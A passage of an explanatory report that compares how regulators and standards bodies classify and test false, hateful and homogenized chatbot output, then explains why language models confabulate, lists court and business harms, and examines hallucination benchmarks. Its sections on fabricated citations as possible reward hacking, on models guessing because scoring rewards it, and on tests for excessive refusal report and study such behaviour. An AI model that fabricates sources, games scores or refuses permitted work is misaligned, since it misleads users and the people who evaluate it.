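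- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in the services with higher safety requirements.

The list covers much that isn't toxic. It includes harming the "national image," which polite criticism of government policy might do. It has no entry for ordinary rudeness, so an insult would have to fall under another entry, such as damage to someone's mental health or reputation.

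Most of the 31 risks on the standard's list are described in only a few words, so the list is not necessarily more precise than a definition would be. Under the standard's reference methods, each company writes its own procedures and criteria for recognising these risks. Two companies could therefore agree that ethnic discrimination is prohibited and still disagree about whether a particular sentence is an example.

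Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses "toxic" only as an example of undesirable content, which it defines as content that is socially harmful ("toxic, hateful, stereotypical"), legally prohibited or against a policy. Because organisations have different policies, what counts as undesirable varies between them. The same answer could be undesirable from a chatbot for children but acceptable from one for criminal lawyers.

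The guidance accounts for local norms more than most guidance does. It warns that universal benchmarks can miss local slang and sensitivities, and suggests SGHateCheck, a set of more than 20,000 prompts in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) about six protected groups. For a Western setting, it suggests a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It recommends that people review borderline answers, since automatic tools often miss implicit hate.

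Singapore and China both test for excessive caution. A chatbot could avoid every hateful answer by refusing to discuss ethnicity at all, but it might then refuse to help a history teacher who asks about a slur on a 1920s poster. Singapore's IMDA advises testing with legitimate requests, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. China's methods require a set of questions that the model should answer, with at least 20 each on subjects such as ethnicity, history and gender.

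The EU code, by contrast, is concerned with harm on a very large scale. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hateful content is not one of the four, but signatories must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code could therefore cover a model that spread hatred widely, but it would not cover a single hateful reply.

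ISO/IEC's documents on bias define it as a systematic difference in the treatment of people, groups or objects. This definition includes a chatbot that insults one ethnic group more often than others, but not one that insults every group equally. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to reduce unwanted bias, but only in systems that assign categories or predict numbers, so it does not apply to chatbots that write text.

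### Homogenization: hardly mentioned

Homogenization is not among the five risks listed by Singapore, the 31 listed by China or the four in the EU code. ISO/IEC's definition of bias does not cover it either, because that definition requires a difference in treatment, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer treats them all alike.

Singapore's omission of homogenization is the most telling. IMDA describes its guidance as aligned with NIST's generative AI profile, so its staff must have seen homogenization on NIST's list. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes an earlier version of IMDA's own list with four risks, to which IMDA has since added bias in decision making but not homogenization. The guidance even recommends repeating tests to ensure that output is consistent. That is sensible for questions about refund policy, but a chatbot that wrote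 the same poem every time would also score well.

The rules on variety in China's standard apply to training data. Providers must use several sources for each language and each type of data, and workers who label examples of useful answers must aim for diversity. These rules could help a model retain rare material, but they don't ensure that its outputs vary, because the sampling temperature also affects how much they vary.

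The most likely explanation is that these documents are written for individual organisations. A company can find a false or hateful answer by reading a single output from its own system. But detecting algorithmic monoculture requires information from many organisations, which a regulator can collect more easily than any single employer can.

### Banks: classifying uses instead of outputs

In April 2026 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, left generative AI out of its guidance on the risks of banks' models because, it said, such models were "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's November framework on "super intelligence" is designed mainly for generative AI models.

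The framework has 16 components, including privacy, testing and third-party risk, but none is a type of faulty output. Instead, the OCC suggests classifying each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Under this approach, a false interest rate is a serious problem in a letter to a customer but a minor one in an internal draft.

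The framework also includes a technical lexicon, but its terms do not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not intend anything in the framework to be an enforceable standard or expect banks to assess themselves against it. Existing law still applies, and a bank whose chatbot misled or discriminated against customers could face legal consequences whatever term the framework used for the fault.

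Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank's monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is good advice, because an average can hide a rare hateful answer. The law firm also lists "concentrations" among the subjects for a bank's internal reports. A bank that takes this to include dependence on one supplier might discover that its lending and fraud systems both rely on the same model. Its report wouldn't show that other banks use that model too, but an examiner who reads several banks' reports could notice.

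### Required pass rates

Of the governments and standards bodies compared here, only China sets general numerical pass marks for a chatbot's output. A company first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must cover 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

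In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Each test must have at least 300 questions. For training data, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, and at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software.

The 90% figure does not mean that one answer in ten to ordinary users may be harmful. The questions are chosen to cover the risks, so failures should be more common in the test than in everyday use. A bigger weakness is that one overall rate can conceal complete failure on a single risk. Suppose a bank of exactly 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on ethnic discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. If the model gave a discriminatory answer to all 25 and made no other mistakes, its rate would be:

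(1,000 − 25) / 1,000 = 97.5%

It would pass easily, and the refusal test might not catch the problem either. That test uses a second bank of at least 500 questions, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks. If the model answered all 20 questions on ethnic discrimination and refused the other 480, its refusal rate would be 96%, just above the pass mark.

IMDA avoids this weakness by recommending that organisations set a separate target for each risk before testing, so that they can't change the targets after seeing the results. It recommends a threshold of zero for illegal content and for severe harms such as encouraging self-harm. For everything else, an organisation can compare its application with human staff, a competitor or an earlier version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default of 95% safe responses over 1,600 prompts. The disadvantage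 is that two organisations can both report a pass with very different targets.

The table brings the documents together. "No entry" means that the document doesn't list the risk as a term or category of its own.

| Document | False output | Hateful content | Homogenization | Status | Test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | Defined as confabulation | Part of a wider category | Defined, together with bias | Voluntary | Suggested actions without numbers |
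| ISO/IEC 22989 draft amendment (JTC 21 in Europe) | Word used, not defined | No entry | No entry | Voluntary; draft | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | No entry | No entry | No entry | Voluntary; 42001 allows certification | The organisation sets its own criteria |
| ISO/IEC documents on bias | No entry | Only as unequal treatment | No entry | Voluntary | Methods without pass marks |
| EU Code of Practice | Mentioned, not defined | Not one of the four main risks | Not one of the four main risks | Voluntary; helps show compliance with binding law | The signatory sets acceptable risk levels |
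| Singapore's Starter Kit | Defined as hallucination and inaccuracy | Part of "undesirable content" | No entry | Voluntary | Zero for illegal content; otherwise the organisation decides |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Gross inaccuracy; false and harmful information | Ethnic hatred and nine kinds of discrimination | No entry | Recommended, but supports mandatory filing | 90% acceptable answers; 95% correct refusals; at most 5% wrong refusals |
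| OCC framework | Not one of the 16 components | Not one of the 16 components | Not one of the 16 components | Guidance for examiners | No pass mark |

### One answer under three frameworks

Suppose visitors ask the museum's chatbot why it displays no old manuscripts from a certain ethnic group. The chatbot replies, politely and confidently, that the group was never intelligent enough to develop writing. In fact, the group has a long written tradition. In a test of 1,000 questions, the chatbot makes this claim in 20 answers, and the other 980 are faultless.

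Under NIST's profile, each of the 20 answers is both a confabulation and hateful content. An evaluator could also record homogenization, because everyone who asks receives the same distorted account. The profile is voluntary, so the museum doesn't have to record or test anything. If it follows the suggested actions, it might label a sample of answers by hand and check the chatbot's sources. It would still have to decide for itself whether 20 bad answers in 1,000 are too many.

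In Singapore, the answers would count as both inaccurate and undesirable, and the museum would test for each problem separately. To test accuracy, it could divide an answer into individual claims and calculate the share that are correct. A reply with five claims, of which only the one about intelligence is false, would score a respectable 80%, however offensive it was. The test for undesirable content would detect the offensive material.

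The result of the second test depends on a legal judgement. If the museum considers the claim merely offensive and adopts the 95% target from Litmus, the chatbot passes with 98%. If its lawyers conclude that the claim breaks Singapore's laws against inciting hostility between racial groups, no failures are allowed and the chatbot fails. The museum should therefore record the reason for its classification as well as the score.

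If the Chinese standard applies to the museum, the claim falls under ethnic discrimination, and possibly also ethnic hatred or false and harmful information. An answer with more than one risk still counts only once, because the pass rate is the share of answers with no listed risk. The chatbot passes this part of the assessment with 98%, above the required 90%. The museum would still have to monitor the service, deal promptly with any safety problems it finds, accept complaints from users and assess the model again after an important update. Assessors could ask for its monitoring logs and its records of how it handled problems.

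How a museum classifies the claim also affects how it fixes the chatbot. If it treats the claim only as hateful, it might add a filter that blocks it. Visitors would no longer see the insult, but they wouldn't learn about the group's manuscripts either, and in China too many such refusals would exceed the 5% limit. If the museum also treats the claim as false, it has a reason to give the chatbot reliable sources on the group's history. China's accuracy entry might not supply that reason, even for a service it covers, because the claim would agree with "mainstream perception" if most people believed the stereotype.

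A museum that operates in both countries couldn't convert one country's score into the other's, because a score of 98% doesn't show which risks the failed answers involved. It would need to keep every test answer and label it separately for falsehood, hatred and possible illegality. If it also kept repeated answers to the same question, it could check for homogenization, which neither country asks it to do.

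## Why do models confabulate, and what harm has it done?

Most standards bodies use "hallucination" for what NIST calls "confabulation", and some philosophers prefer "bullshit" to either. The choice matters because each word suggests a different explanation of what happens when a chatbot makes up a name for a museum's founder.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. A language model that outputs a false name hasn't misperceived anything. "Hallucination" also suggests a temporary malfunction, but the model generates false names in the same way as true ones. However, the technical meaning is now well established, and someone who knows it is unlikely to think that the software perceives things that aren't there. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala,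 2023) notes that by 2023 the Merriam-Webster dictionary included the definition "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm".

"Confabulation" also comes from medicine. Some people with memory disorders, such as Korsakoff syndrome, fill gaps in their memory with invented events that they believe to be true. The comparison is closer, since a model also produces plausible detail where it lacks a fact. But a patient has beliefs and a damaged memory, so NIST's preferred word still attributes some human traits to software. A defender of the term can reply that a technical term only has to capture the relevant similarity, which here is filling a gap.

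Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the medical comparison. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who tries to hide the truth, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. They argue that language models are indifferent to whether their output is true. They distinguish a weaker kind of bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from a stronger kind that also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

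The stronger kind of bullshit is hard to attribute to software. In a passage that Language Log quotes in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", and a program may have no enterprise to conceal. The weaker kind avoids this objection, but it doesn't separate true answers from false ones. Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false, so if a chatbot's answers are bullshit, the true ones are too. The word may describe how a model works, but an evaluator counting errors still needs another word for the false answers.

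### Facts that appear only once

A model can confabulate even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and Vempala prove this for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. One of their examples is who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

Suppose the training data consists of a million documents, each reporting one lunch, and 500,000 of them report a lunch that no other document mentions. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing takes this share, one half, as the approximate chance that the next document will report a lunch that isn't in the training data.

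Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A calibrated model of lunch reports must therefore assign about half of its probability to reports that were not in the training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so any new report it generates is almost certainly false.

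With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala's bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents. If miscalibration is 5% and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the lunch example gives:

0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 44%

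The result assumes that the documents are independent samples, contain no falsehoods and state at most one fact each. It also assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts, that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Some of these assumptions could fail in practice. If many people ate the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the pattern and make fewer mistakes.

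The bound helps to explain why models rarely get national capitals wrong but often invent a founder for a small museum, whose real founder may be named on only one web page. It does not explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that a publication's title usually appears many times, because authors, universities and indexes all publicise it. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title reliably.

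Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between calibration and hallucination experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. When they made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, hallucination fell. This fits the formula, in which greater miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to errors of every kind. They begin with an easier task than writing, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test by labelling a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise.

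They then prove that a model's error rate in writing is tied to its error rate on the test:

generation error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the cutoff occur in the model's output and in the training text.

The factor of two comes from two kinds of mistake:

- **A false statement passes as valid.** The model generates it with a probability above 1/E, but it makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.
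- **A valid statement fails.** The model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model must still generate low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training text. There are too few valid ones to account for that share, so most of what it generates there is false.

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of the test statements about birthdays and δ is 0.02. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Applying the bound to each person's birthday gives:

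2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.02 ≈ 17%

The model would therefore give a wrong date at least 17% of the time. This result assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible statements, but it doesn't depend on the model's architecture. It holds even if the training text contains many examples of "I don't know", so adding more wouldn't by itself solve the problem. The earlier result about one-off facts is a special case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

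The newer bound also covers mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. The letters were in the prompt, but models process tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

Both theorems apply to calibrated models, and post-training often makes a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that errors are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid false statements by replying "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer. Yet chatbots often guess even after post-training.

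### When guessing pays

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess scores:

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

The table gives the average score of an answer at three levels of confidence. Abstention always scores 0.

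| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Without a penalty, answering never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up favouring models that guess.

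Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a way to reduce confabulation in four models. Each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With a one-point penalty for errors, this method raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.52. Without the penalty, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Together, these scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%.

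The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. When they did this, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the remedy still scored below zero, worse than if it had never answered.

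This experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a less reliable system look better. The researchers didn't train models under different rules, so the experiment doesn't show that such rules caused today's models to guess.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models before and after post-training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. A model might do this by earning approval for answers that look well sourced, even if the sources don't exist. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in base models.

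Naboulsi expected that, if rewards were responsible, post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, so it will supply references on request whether or not it has real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", since settling the matter would require changing the reward during training.

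### Can a model tell what it doesn't know?

The incentive account assumes that a model has an internal signal of whether it has learned an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, represents statistical associations between tokens rather than facts about the world. Where the training data is sparse, they say, it continues the pattern with plausible fiction. They conclude that better scoring could change the style of its answers but could not enable it to detect when it lacks a fact.

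Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has found evidence against the strongest version of this claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Features that lead the model to decline a question were active by default. A familiar name activated other features that suppressed the default ones, allowing the model to answer.

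The researchers tested this with an invented person, Michael Batkin. The model normally declined to answer when asked which sport he played, but when they artificially activated the features for familiar names, it answered that he played chess. They also found an error that fits the same mechanism but occurred without their intervention. The model was asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining, even though the model couldn't supply a correct title.

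In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models for athletes, films, cities and songs. By altering these features, they could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Features they found in the base model also affected the chat version, which suggests that post-training uses an existing signal.

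These studies examined a few older, fairly small models, with methods that reveal only part of what happens inside them. Still, they make it hard to argue that a transformer cannot register any difference between the known and the unknown. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case about what the signal lacks. A model can recognise a museum's name without having information about who founded it, and nothing in the mechanism checks the answer against the world.

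Their own remedy is an external program that compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments. This is good evidence for external checks where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't prove that changes in training can't help. They also argue that a model must always produce some output, which is true, but that output can be "I don't know".

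A more general objection comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' program that answers a few questions and otherwise abstains, because Xu and colleagues' definition seems to count an abstention as a failure, whereas Kalai and colleagues count only false statements.

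The structural and incentive accounts can both be partly right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits guarantee some errors and that evaluation practices add to them. The structural account best explains why a base model invents a museum's founder, while incentives help explain why a chatbot presents the invented name without any warning.

### Invented cases in court

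Legal filings provide the best record of harm, because judges and opposing lawyers check citations and courts publish their decisions. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief full of cases invented by ChatGPT, as Nadia Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a worldwide database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it misses cases where nobody noticed. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most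 cases involve people who represent themselves.

The number of cases per quarter has fallen in 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and considers the number of cases small overall. The decline may also be partly due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, but it contained only 712 at the end of 2025, so more than 200 must have been added later. The counts for recent quarters could rise in the same way.

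The errors may also be changing. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court said that they now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to catch than an invented case because the cited case is real and a search will find it. Specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents can still make such errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools.

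Many courts only issue a warning, but three decisions in Charlotin's database from spring 2026 had more serious outcomes:

- On April 22, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist.
- On April 24, the Supreme Court of Alabama penalised a lawyer $17,200 over five invented cases and three false quotations, and referred the matter to the bar.
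- On May 5, the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. It also vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back.

In Quebec and Georgia, the errors affected official decisions as well as one side's arguments. The people involved had to repeat part of the process, a harm that counts of cases or fines don't measure.

In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 28. The following week, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an invented case in the High Court (quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so a lawyer can pick up a confabulation without opening a chatbot.

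### An airline, a consultancy and the news

On February 14, 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

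It is uncertain whether the chatbot used a language model, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the technology, and Moffatt's conversation was shortly before ChatGPT's release. The ruling matters more for its treatment of responsibility. The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

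In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte had to correct a report it wrote for the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report examined a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The original version also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

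In the corrected version, published in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and it agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even so, readers had lost a way to verify the reasoning because they could not look up the fabricated references.

AI assistants' answers about the news reach far more people than court filings or consultancy reports. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

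The 45% figure includes answers that lacked context or failed to separate opinion from fact, so it is not a confabulation rate. The 20% figure is closer, but it combines invented details with outdated information. For example, some assistants still named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. They had not invented that answer, which was true when developers collected the training data. But a user who relied on it would have been just as wrong as one who relied on an invented answer.

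## How is confabulation measured, and why do the figures disagree?

Researchers measure confabulation in four main ways. The table applies each of them to the museum's chatbot.

| Measurement | What goes in | What the grader compares | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | "Who founded the museum?" | The answer with a reference answer | Shares of right, wrong and missing answers |
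| Faithfulness to a document | A history of the museum and a request to summarise it | The summary with the history | Share of summaries without unsupported claims |
| Long answers split into claims | "Tell me about the museum" | Each claim with outside evidence | Share of claims that the evidence supports |
| Self-contradiction | The founder question, asked several times | The answers with one another | A score for how far they disagree |

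Only the tests that ask short questions, and those that split an answer into separate claims, check whether the answer is true. The document test checks only whether a summary matches its source, so a faithful summary of a mistaken history passes. A model that gives the same false name every time also passes the test for self-contradiction.

### Short factual questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. One trainer wrote each question and its answer, a second trainer answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A ChatGPT-based classifier compares a model's response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.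 The researchers checked 300 of these marks themselves and disagreed with two.

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately harder than everyday ones. Trainers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong, so a model's error rate on the benchmark overstates how often it misinforms ordinary users. The researchers also estimated that about 3% of the questions were defective, for example because reputable sources gave different dates.

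Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google later revised the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and cut the set to 1,000 questions on a wider mix of topics. They also allowed a margin of error in numerical answers. The original grader marked a model wrong for giving 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers on certain missions in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282. The new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

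That change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The team then dropped 73 of the easiest questions, and the score fell to 55.6. The model did not change in either case. Haas and colleagues also found that models score almost perfectly when they can use tools such as web search, so the test measures what a model can recall and is a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that looks things up.

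The AA-Omniscience benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A program generated the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert could answer them. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For instance, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct.

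### How abstention changes the ranking

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right / all questions) | 60% | 50% | A |
| Error rate over all questions | 40% | 10% | B |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 40/100 = 40% | 10/60 ≈ 17% | B |
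| AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" (wrong / all that were not right) | 40/40 = 100% | 10/50 = 20% | B |
| Net score (right − wrong, per 100 questions) | 20 | 40 | B |

Ranking by accuracy alone puts A first and so rewards guessing. Which model is more useful depends on how harmful errors are. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 10L, which are equal when L is one third. A is more useful when L is lower, as for a quiz player who loses nothing by guessing, and B is more useful when L is higher, as for a lawyer for whom a false citation is far worse than no citation.

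The "hallucination rate" is the easiest of these figures to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which is why Model A's rate is 100% even though most of its answers are right. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

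SimpleQA uses an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right. It works out as:

F = 2 × right answers / (questions + attempts)

This gives model A an F-score of 120/200, or 60%, and model B 100/160, or 62.5%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score still leaves an incentive to guess. An extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Model B would therefore gain by guessing whenever it was more than about 31% sure, even though most guesses near that level would be wrong.

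Any figure used alone can be gamed or misread. A model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the rest has no errors among its attempts. A model that always abstains gets a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The safest practice is to publish the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

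Real rankings change with the measure as much as the invented one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 19% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, which put it ninth of 13 models by accuracy. But it attempted only 36% of the questions, and 54% of those attempts were correct, the second-best result. Its accuracy was low largely because it abstained so often, although choosing easier questions may have raised its score on the ones it attempted.

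### Faithfulness to a document

Vectara, a company that builds document search tools, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising articles. The articles come from a dataset that the company doesn't publish. Vectara's own classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

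FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests longer and more varied tasks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts that contain a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The requests include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response and fail it if it contains any unsupported claim. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

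A model could avoid unsupported claims by writing almost nothing. If asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it could reply that wind is clean but has some challenges. The judges in FACTS Grounding therefore also disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, so a response can fail without containing a false or unsupported statement.

The two approaches can give very different figures for the same model. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a 12% hallucination rate for GPT-4.1 on FaithJudge, a newer leaderboard connected with Vectara that gives its judge model human-annotated examples. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-4.1 passed 46% of the time, a failure rate of 54%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates were 6% on FaithJudge and 30% on FACTS Grounding. Both tests rank Gemini 2.5 Flash well ahead of GPT-4.1, even though the rates they report differ widely.

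Part of the gap may come from the judges. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to detecting grounded and ungrounded responses. The human raters rejected about 21% of the responses as ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 rejected 36% (115 responses), including 69 that the human raters had accepted.

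Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) and GPT-5 (72%) had lower raw agreement with people than a judge that approved everything (79%). The comparison suggests that FACTS Grounding makes models look less faithful than human raters would, though the judges may also have noticed some errors that people missed.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography or a history of a museum may contain dozens of claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show how many are wrong. LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts, is used with a method called SAFE that checks claims individually. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches Google for evidence. It then labels each relevant fact as supported or not.

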